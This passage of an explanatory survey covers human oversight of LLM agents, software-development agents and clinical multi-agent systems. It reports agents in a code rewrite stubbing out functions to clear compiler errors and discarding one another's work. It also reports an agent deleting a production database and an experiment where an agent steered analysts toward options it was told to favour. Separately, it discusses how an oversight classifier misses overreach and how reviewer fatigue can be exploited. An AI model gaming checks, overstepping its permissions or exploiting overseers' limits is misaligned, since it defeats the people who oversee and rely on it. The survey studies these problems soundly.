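Adding a person to an AI system had mixed results even before LLM agents. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Martech Zone gives the paper's average effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a strict comparison, because the combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, or the reverse.

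According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content, but often fell short on decisions. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was 73% accurate and giving people the final decision made the results worse. A person can improve on an AI's decisions only by recognising which ones are wrong, and someone who is worse at the task than the AI will often overrule correct decisions.

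Most of these systems only gave advice. A later experiment by Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin comes closer to current practice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and told the agent to favour it and argue for it without distorting the data.

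The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Those who had stated their own preference first switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Recording a view in advance, one of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies, is therefore weak protection by itself. It may still have helped, but we can't tell from this experiment, which didn't compare analysts who had to record a view with those who didn't.

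The effect on the analysts' final advice was smaller. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% recommended expanding the programme when the agent's choices favoured it and 36% when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main model (p = 0.069). Because both options were reasonable, following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. TecnoAndroid also describes a study by Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues in which 3,132 people received deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

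### How many agents one reviewer can handle

If n agents each make q requests an hour and a decision takes t minutes, the work takes n × q × t minutes of review per hour. Suppose a developer runs five agents that each need approval 12 times an hour, and a careful decision takes two minutes. The reviews then take

5 × 12 × 2 = 120 minutes

for every hour of agent work, which would occupy two people full time. A developer who can spare 30 minutes an hour can make 15 careful decisions, enough for one agent. The other requests have to wait, run without review or get less attention. At 30 seconds each, all 60 fit into half an hour, but the developer is then working at about the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with no time for anything complicated.

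Over ten hours, these agents make 600 requests. If 2% are dangerous, the reviewer has to find 12. The next table compares three ways to find them, using Anthropic's detection rates for rapid human review and for the classifier. The 90% detection rate for careful human review is an assumption.

| Method | Human time | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 600 for 30 seconds each | 300 minutes | 1.6 |
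| Review a random 150 for two minutes each | 300 minutes | 2.7 |
| Let a classifier screen all 600, and review what it blocks for two minutes each | about 26 minutes | 10.7 |

The last row assumes that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe requests, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' sessions, and that the person upholds every correct block. The rates come from different settings, so the table is only illustrative, but it shows why spreading a person's attention evenly over every request is a poor use of it.

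*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) likewise treats human attention as a limited resource that each escalation uses up. Suppose ten of a day's 200 requests are dangerous, and eight of those are among the 20 riskiest. A fresh reviewer who reads only those 20 and catches half of the dangerous ones stops four. If the same reviewer has to read all 200 and tiredness reduces detection to 20%, they catch only two, so the extra reviews make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by provoking many harmless requests before the harmful one. Turan's results come from modelling and still need testing with people.

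### Sampling, reversible actions and narrower permissions

A company can let agents finish their work and inspect a random sample afterwards. This is good at finding recurring faults. If a reviewer reads 10% of runs, a fault that affects 20 runs has an 88% chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a fault that affects one run has a 10% chance. Sampling therefore suits quality control but can't prevent a rare disaster.

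Oversight works best when mistakes are reversible. Making actions reversible, as Railway did with its delay before deletion, gives people time to notice a problem without having to predict it. In its February study, Anthropic used a model to estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. If the five agents in the example together make 300 tool calls an hour, about two or three would need approval for being irreversible, and reviewing them would take about five minutes. Reversibility isn't a complete test of danger, though, because reading private data changes nothing in the system, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

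Restricting an agent's permissions requires no attention during the run, but someone has to write the restrictions. Users do this badly when a tool makes it easy to postpone the decision. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 rules for types of action. They settled the decision in advance in 26 rules and had the agent ask later in the other 114. Of the 148 actions that ran despite going beyond the user's task, participants had approved 133 when asked. Banning all use of private data would have stopped every overreaching action of that type without blocking any action the tasks required.

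Permission tools can also infer the wrong preferences from a user's choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue rather than preference. A program that learns new permissions from past clicks could therefore turn an inattentive approval into a permanent rule. The study also recommends that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out that whole type of action.

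### Automated reviewers and shared errors

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without review, but a classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

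The 89% detection rate came from clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

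An agent that oversteps in this way has often misjudged what the user consented to, and the classifier may make the same mistake because both are Claude models with related training. Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier, so that the agent's arguments and text from malicious web pages can't persuade it to approve an action. But the classifier still reads the same user messages and can misread them in the same way. Running another company's model on the same 52 cases would help show how many misses come from shared training.

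Outside tests of auto mode have had mixed results. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs found that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of what the classifier adds, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off.

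In a multi-agent system, an automated reviewer has to trace where an instruction came from, because a subagent receives the orchestrator's assignment as if it were a user's request, and a forbidden task can look authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts and can block it. It also checks the subagent's actions before the results return, but then it only adds a warning, a kind of measure that had little effect in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

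Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares proposed actions with the user's restrictions. When used to block actions, it reduced the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Anthropic advises users to review changes to important infrastructure themselves rather than rely on its auto mode. Current evidence best supports limiting an agent's permissions first, screening the remaining actions automatically, and having people review only the few decisions consequential enough to examine carefully.

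### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law demands more than a person's presence. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
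- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But a provider that relies on an approval button would have trouble showing that its oversight is effective if reviewers miss most dangerous requests. Awareness of bias may not be enough either. In the experiment with analysts, 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire thought their recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules give little guidance on whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision.

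The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many organisations aren't yet prepared to stop an AI system quickly. *rsa 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, gives early results of a 2026 poll. In the poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

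## Software development

Programmers could undo changes, run automatic checks and schedule reviews long before LLM agents existed. Software development therefore shows how agents perform where there are already many of the safeguards that overseers want in other fields.

### Why software suits agents

Programs, their documentation and their error messages are all text, so a language model can read and change them directly. An agent can also find out quickly whether a change works. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer, catches many mistakes and reports where it found them. An automated test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. In much other office work, an agent learns of a mistake only when a person points it out.

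Version control makes most changes reversible. Git stores earlier versions of a project's files, and an agent can work on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version until somebody merges it. If the changes are bad, a developer can delete the branch. Git protects only the files it tracks, so it couldn't have restored the production database that an agent deleted at PocketOS.

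Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write. They rarely show whether the next programmer will understand the code, an attacker could exploit it, or users wanted the feature. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He used to look for security flaws in companies' products, and he worries that programmers will deploy software they have never checked themselves.

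### From a simulated company to one loop

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, imitate the organisation of a software company. In MetaGPT, a product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. The agents pass one another structured documents. ChatDev divides a project into design, coding and testing. In each phase, agents discuss the work in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

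Companies divide work by role partly because people specialise, but agents that run on the same model have the same knowledge whatever their job titles. A job title also doesn't give a reviewer any new evidence, as ChatDev's faulty chess program showed.

GitHub Copilot, a commercial product, began as an assistant inside the programmer's editor. According to the GitHub FAQ that Weber cites, it is called "copilot" rather than "autopilot" because a developer should review the code before anyone compiles or runs it. GitHub has since added an agent mode with the reason-and-act loop and subagents that Weber found at four major providers. In this mode the model chooses each next step, whereas MetaGPT and ChatDev follow a sequence that their developers fixed in advance.

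### One bug report, from ticket to merged change

Suppose a library in New York charges late fees for some books returned on the due date. A librarian reports the bug, and a developer assigns the report to a coding agent.

1. The agent starts a subagent to find the code that calculates fees. The subagent reads 40 files and returns a short note, which names the function and mentions that the system records returns in UTC, the international reference time. The main agent's context now contains the note instead of 40 files.
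2. The main agent suspects that an evening return falls on the next day in UTC. It writes a test in which a reader returns a book at 9 p.m. on 10 June, the due date, and should pay nothing. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
3. New York is four hours behind UTC in June, so the agent subtracts four hours before it compares the dates. The new test and all the older ones pass.
4. The agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch that displays the changed lines. A server runs all the tests again on a clean machine, a practice called continuous integration.
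5. A reviewing agent with its own context reads the changes. It objects that New York is five hours behind UTC in winter, so a book returned at 11:30 p.m. in January would still incur a fee. The first agent replaces the fixed number with a proper time-zone rule and adds a January test.
6. A developer reads the pull request and asks what will happen to readers who have already paid. She opens a separate ticket for refunds, approves the change and merges it.

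The agent's first repair passed every test because the agent had made the same mistaken assumption in the test and the code. No test could have revealed the question of refunds, because refunds concern the library's obligations rather than the program. Until the merge, each mistake wasted only time and tokens.

### Three large parallel projects

In 2026, developers published accounts of far larger runs, in which many agents changed the same codebase at once. The three accounts below are by people who built the systems. Wilson Lin works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and Carlini and Jarred Sumner work for Anthropic, whose models they used. Companies also choose which experiments to publish.

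| | Cursor's web browser | Anthropic's C compiler | Bun's move from Zig to Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at one time | hundreds | 16 | about 64 at peak |
| Coordination | planners, workers and a judge | lock files and git, with no orchestrator | scripted loops of writing, review and repair |
| Duration | close to a week | two weeks | 11 days |
| Size | over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | about 1 million lines added |
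| Cost | no price given | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Known problems | agents drift and sometimes run far too long | inefficient output, missing parts | 19 regressions, since fixed |

Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor began with agents of equal status, which claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, so 20 of them achieved about as much as two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe edits because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

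Cursor next gave the agents different jobs. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers complete the tasks without coordinating with one another. After each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts with fresh contexts. Cursor also tried a separate agent for merging work and resolving conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

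Lin provides the browser's source code and a screenshot but no test results, so his account is better evidence about coordination than about the browser's quality. Cursor also used agents to replace one framework with another in its own product. The change took over three weeks and added 266,000 lines. The new code passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

Carlini's compiler project used equal agents and locks, the arrangement that had failed at Cursor. Each agent worked in its own copy of the project and claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced one of them to choose another. An agent locked only its own task, while Cursor's agents all had to wait for the same file. The compiler project had hundreds of separate failing tests, so an agent could usually find another task.

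That advantage disappeared when the agents tried to compile Linux. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random majority of the files and left the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled; otherwise, dividing those files further could narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different bug.

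The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports that Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the compiler framework LLVM, compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

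The translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust had a more exact specification, because a working version already existed. Bun runs and builds JavaScript software, and it consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, which had led to crashes and leaks in Bun, whereas Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes supervising the translation alone, using about 50 automated workflows and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

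Sumner first spent about three hours working with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, agents were running git commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. In each loop, one agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied their corrections.

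The first full translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflows distributed as tasks. Some agents then removed errors by replacing functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He generally changed the instructions that produced a mistake instead of correcting the code by hand.

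Sumner merged the new version of Bun after every test had passed on six platforms. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests and made almost 1.4 million checks. The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that had worked before. One came from a line that both checked a value and added a file to a list. In Zig the line always ran, but the Rust equivalent is left out of release versions, so the feature worked in the developers' debugging version and broke in the one for users. The new version was still a preview when Sumner published the count, so users may have found more faults since.

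Reading all 1,009,272 added lines at one line per second would take 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Sumner read many of them alongside the original, but relied largely on checking that the reviewing agents caught real discrepancies. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the same work, though nobody has tested that estimate. Sumner also said that Claude Code already ran on the Rust code. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports that statement.

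### One writer or several?

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the best-known case against dividing such work among agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article gives the example of a request for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, another builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a third agent has to combine them. Giving both subagents the full task history would prevent some misunderstandings, but they could still choose incompatible visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing.

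Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. A programmer who writes a function also decides what to name things, how to report errors and what to do with an empty input, usually without announcing any of it. Suppose a task leaves ten such choices open, each with two reasonable options, and every agent independently picks the more common option 80% of the time. Two agents then agree on a given choice with probability

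0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

and on all ten with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. A single agent can look up what it decided earlier. Yan therefore recommended one agent with one continuous history, and a separate model to condense that history when it grew too long.

Yan's argument is weaker against subagents that only read. A subagent that finds the fee function supplies a fact and leaves the main agent to decide what to do about it. Yan approved of Claude Code's subagents, which in June 2025 usually answered questions and wrote no code. Anthropic published its account of the multi-agent research system the day after Yan's argument appeared, and he has since said that his company and Anthropic both saw read-only work as the first good use of several agents. Kim and colleagues' finding that no type of team beat a single agent on reported software faults also fits his position.

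Cosine, another vendor, rejected Yan's argument against multi-agent systems outright. Its *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares dismissing such systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison partly supports Yan's argument, because programmers using several cores at once had to prevent simultaneous changes to the same data.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (April 2026) revises his earlier advice and reports that several agents now work well together if only one writes and the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. Yan doesn't say how many of the reported bugs are false alarms or how many bugs the reviewer misses.

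The reviewer works best without the writer's history, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share as much context as possible. He argues that a long history weakens a model's attention, and that a reviewer who sees only the code can question an instruction the writer accepted. Because this reviewer doesn't know what the user asked for, Cognition's writing agent checks the objections against the user's instructions before acting on them. This prevents some unwanted changes, but it also lets the writing agent decide which criticisms of its own code to act on.

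For larger tasks, Cognition lets one Devin divide a project among others that run in parallel. Cognition says the first Devin can send the others corrections, read their full histories and stop any that go off track. Because these agents write code, the arrangement stretches the single-writer rule. According to Yan, the managing agents gave overly detailed instructions without enough context about the code, and treated the other agents as if they had the same information when they didn't. He still considers free negotiation among many agents "mostly a distraction".

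The large projects don't settle the dispute. Yan, who puts Cursor's browser at 200,000 lines rather than over a million, says that such demonstrations have a simple, verifiable measure of success, which most real software lacks. Bun's agents could make few conflicting design choices, because the old program determined the behaviour and the guide determined the style. A team building a new product would have to decide both first.

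### When review becomes the bottleneck

Writing code faster gives reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, although a target like this encourages it. The number of files in each pull request stayed the same, and the gain began when a developer started using AI, not when management announced the target. It took about nine months of use to reach a doubling. They estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and changed about 2.2 times as many lines.

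Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up 8% from 14.1. If they review one another's work and spend the same share of their time on it as before, the review time per changed line falls by about half. Work outside normal hours also rose, from 7% to 11% of activity. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, to 2.6 times their former number. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones introduced with AI. They also categorized pull requests by title, and AI tools write titles more uniformly than people do.

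AI tools also increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of AI use with the GitHub activity of over 100,000 developers. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 40% with code-completion tools. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. MIT Sloan reports that AI users started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total use did not increase.

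Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI doesn't replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weights for AI effort A and human effort H, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) rises to 2.8 times its old level while human effort (H) stays at 1, output grows by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why a much faster coding agent may add little if the same people still have to decide, review and release.

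Engineers can review an agent's plan before it writes any code. Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, built HULA ("human-in-the-loop LLM-based agents") for its own engineers. A planning agent reads a ticket and proposes which files to change and how. The engineer edits or approves the plan, a coding agent carries it out, and the engineer reviews the code before opening a pull request. The engineer can therefore catch a wrong approach in a short plan instead of a long set of changes. Atlassian's engineers felt that HULA saved effort on straightforward tasks, but some had concerns about the quality of its code, so the final review is still necessary.

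### Who can direct a coding agent

People focus on planning when they work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

A model rated each user's expertise in the task, which can differ from their profession. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. "Verified success" required both a judgement that the user had achieved their goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests or an explicit confirmation.

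| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. An expert's prompt also led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's.

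Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and corrections also depend on how well a session is going. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code after the session. If a novice's late-fee repair passed a June test, it would count as a verified success in these data, though the novice might not know to check whether it also works in January.

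## Clinical decision support

A doctor who follows an agent's diagnosis may wait weeks to learn whether it was right, whereas a programmer can run an agent's code and soon see whether it works. An unnecessary operation also can't be reversed the way a code change can. The strength of the evidence from a study of clinical agents depends largely on whether it uses exam questions, simulated patients or real care. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have one correct answer. With simulated patients, the agent has to gather the facts itself, but nobody's health is at stake, so only studies of real care can show whether patients do better.

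### One patient, four arrangements

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells his doctor that he has been tired for two months. A blood test shows anaemia from a lack of iron. The doctor suspects his diet and plans to prescribe iron tablets, but she doesn't know that he takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and slow bleeding is a common cause of iron deficiency at his age. The tablets might improve his blood count while the bleeding continues.

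| Arrangement | What happens in this case | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model advises the doctor | She describes the case and asks what she has missed | Internal audit of real visits |
| A simulated panel discusses the case | Agents playing a blood specialist, a stomach specialist and a general practitioner read the record and agree on an answer | Examination questions and published case reports |
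| An agent interviews the patient | It asks about medicines and bleeding, then drafts a note and a message for the doctor to edit | Simulated consultations with actors |
| A model checks the doctor's work | It reads the record as she types and raises an alert when she plans treatment without looking for a cause | Randomised studies of real care |

Only the interviewing agent can ask the patient about ibuprofen. The other three arrangements depend on what the doctor has written down, although a good response may prompt the doctor to ask the patient. Adding specialists to the panel doesn't change this, because they all read the same record.

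### Panels that answer examination questions

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed using either one agent or a team, depending on the difficulty of the case. A moderator agent rates each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single agent answers low-complexity questions. For moderate ones, a recruiter agent selects specialist agents, who discuss the case until they agree or reach a limit, and the moderator gives them feedback when they disagree. For high-complexity questions, several teams work in sequence and write reports, which a final agent uses to decide.

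MDAgents had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks, mostly with GPT-4. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, it answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 83.9% for the best single-agent method and 81.3% for the best fixed team. Each benchmark contributed only 50 questions, so the lead over the single agent on MedQA is two or three questions.

The choice of arrangement seemed to matter more than the size of the team. On text questions, MDAgents reached 81.2% when it matched the arrangement to the question. When every question went to the same arrangement, it reached 64.2% with one agent, 71.6% with a discussion group, and 65.8% with the sequence of teams.

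This advantage did not carry over to newer models. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested MDAgents and five other medical multi-agent systems with models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions, three of them about medical images. MDAgents beat the same model working alone in nine of the 24 combinations of model and question set, tied in six and lost in nine. Across all 24, models working alone averaged 73.7% correct, and the six multi-agent systems averaged between 70.2% and 74.3%.

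The averages combine large gains and large losses. On one set of radiology questions, all six teams scored higher (72% to 79%) than Gemini 3 Flash alone (69%). All six scored lower than GPT-5.2 alone on questions about research abstracts (67% to 72%, against 77%). Each result is based on about 100 questions. The single model also gave only one direct answer, so by the equal-budget argument the teams had an advantage, but most of them did not benefit from it.

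### False agreement inside the panel

Doctors might treat agreement among a panel of LLM agents as a second opinion. To find out whether they should, Zhu and colleagues used a model to audit the panels' discussions in 14,400 cases.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views without adding evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent in a specialist role offers only general knowledge | 42.7% |
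| The answer follows an agent's title or style instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| An agent reports a finding that the case doesn't contain | 16.6% |
| The answer rests on reasons that contradict one another | 5.5% |
| The answer drops a correct minority view | 5.1% |

In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that combined their answers described the conflict as a difference in terminology. In another, an agent playing a radiologist noticed that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the final answer followed two agents who thought the spaces were normal. Some panels lacked the right expertise. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, one system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist.

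The 5.1% rate of lost minority views looks small partly because many cases have no correct minority view to lose. In the second and third rounds, the failure appeared in 17% to 19% of the steps that combined opinions or made a decision. This increase doesn't prove that longer discussion causes the failure, because several of these systems start another round only if the agents still disagree, which leaves the more contentious cases in the later rounds.

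The auditor was also stricter than human experts. Zhu and colleagues asked clinicians to judge 400 of its decisions, half of which reported a failure. A majority of them rejected 48 of those 200 reports (24%), while the auditor missed only six failures. The true failure rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table, although the auditor's accuracy varied by type of failure.

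In the anaemia case, two agents might blame the patient's diet while the stomach specialist recommends looking for a bleed. The summary "The panel agrees on iron deficiency" would be accurate but would omit the disagreement that matters most to the patient. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors the votes, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions. That would help, but it would give doctors more to read, and the study didn't test whether they would use it.

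### What MAI-DxO's panel adds to its model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient and, as in a clinic, has to decide what to ask and which tests to order before committing to a diagnosis. A separate model holds the full case and reveals a finding only on request. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, this model invents a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

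Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a single model to play a five-member panel that works through the cases. One member ranks the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth member objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
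|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Panel using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels, with a final panel to choose | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates based on one US health system's prices, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor. They exclude the cost of running the model, which was about $0.15 per case.

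Most of the difference in accuracy between the panel and the doctors comes from o3. With no budget limit, the panel scored 62.0 percentage points higher than the doctors, while o3 alone scored 58.7 points higher. The 3.3-point difference between the panel and o3 was not statistically significant. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. Combining several panels produced a significant gain with o3, but that version also benefits from repeated attempts.

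The panel most clearly helped o3 by reducing the cost of tests, by 40% without a budget and by almost 70% with one. In one case, a hospital patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795.

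Even the saving may not require a panel. When o3 worked alone, its instructions were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, whereas the panel had a member whose job was to save money. A fairer baseline would be a single agent that is also instructed to limit costs.

The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because the published cases are online. In practice, the doctors could have consulted a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their lead.

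The journal selects cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients is healthy. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would order unnecessary tests or diagnose disease in a healthy person. Those errors could matter a great deal for a patient who is tired from a few weeks of bad sleep.

### An agent interviews, a doctor decides

Google's AMIE is a conversational system for medical consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a restricted version, guardrailed AMIE, that takes the patient's history but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor. It is not allowed to suggest a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change.

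1. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms, medicines and history. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps from the patient, and asks further questions to narrow the list.
2. A guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains individual advice, the agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts.
3. The dialogue agent summarises what it has heard, and the patient can correct it.
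4. A third agent writes a medical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
5. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits the note and the message, and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

In the example, the agent would probably learn about the ibuprofen at the first step. If the patient asked whether he had an ulcer, it would have to leave the question to the doctor. It also couldn't tell him to stop taking the ibuprofen, so he might continue until the doctor had read the case. The doctor can read it at any convenient time, which makes the arrangement efficient but delays the advice.

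Vedadi and colleagues tested the system in text consultations with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They compared it with two groups of clinicians who worked under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
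| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after the doctor's review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though it covered only 64.2% of them. Reviewing one of its cases took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. However, the restrictions suited the agent better than the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

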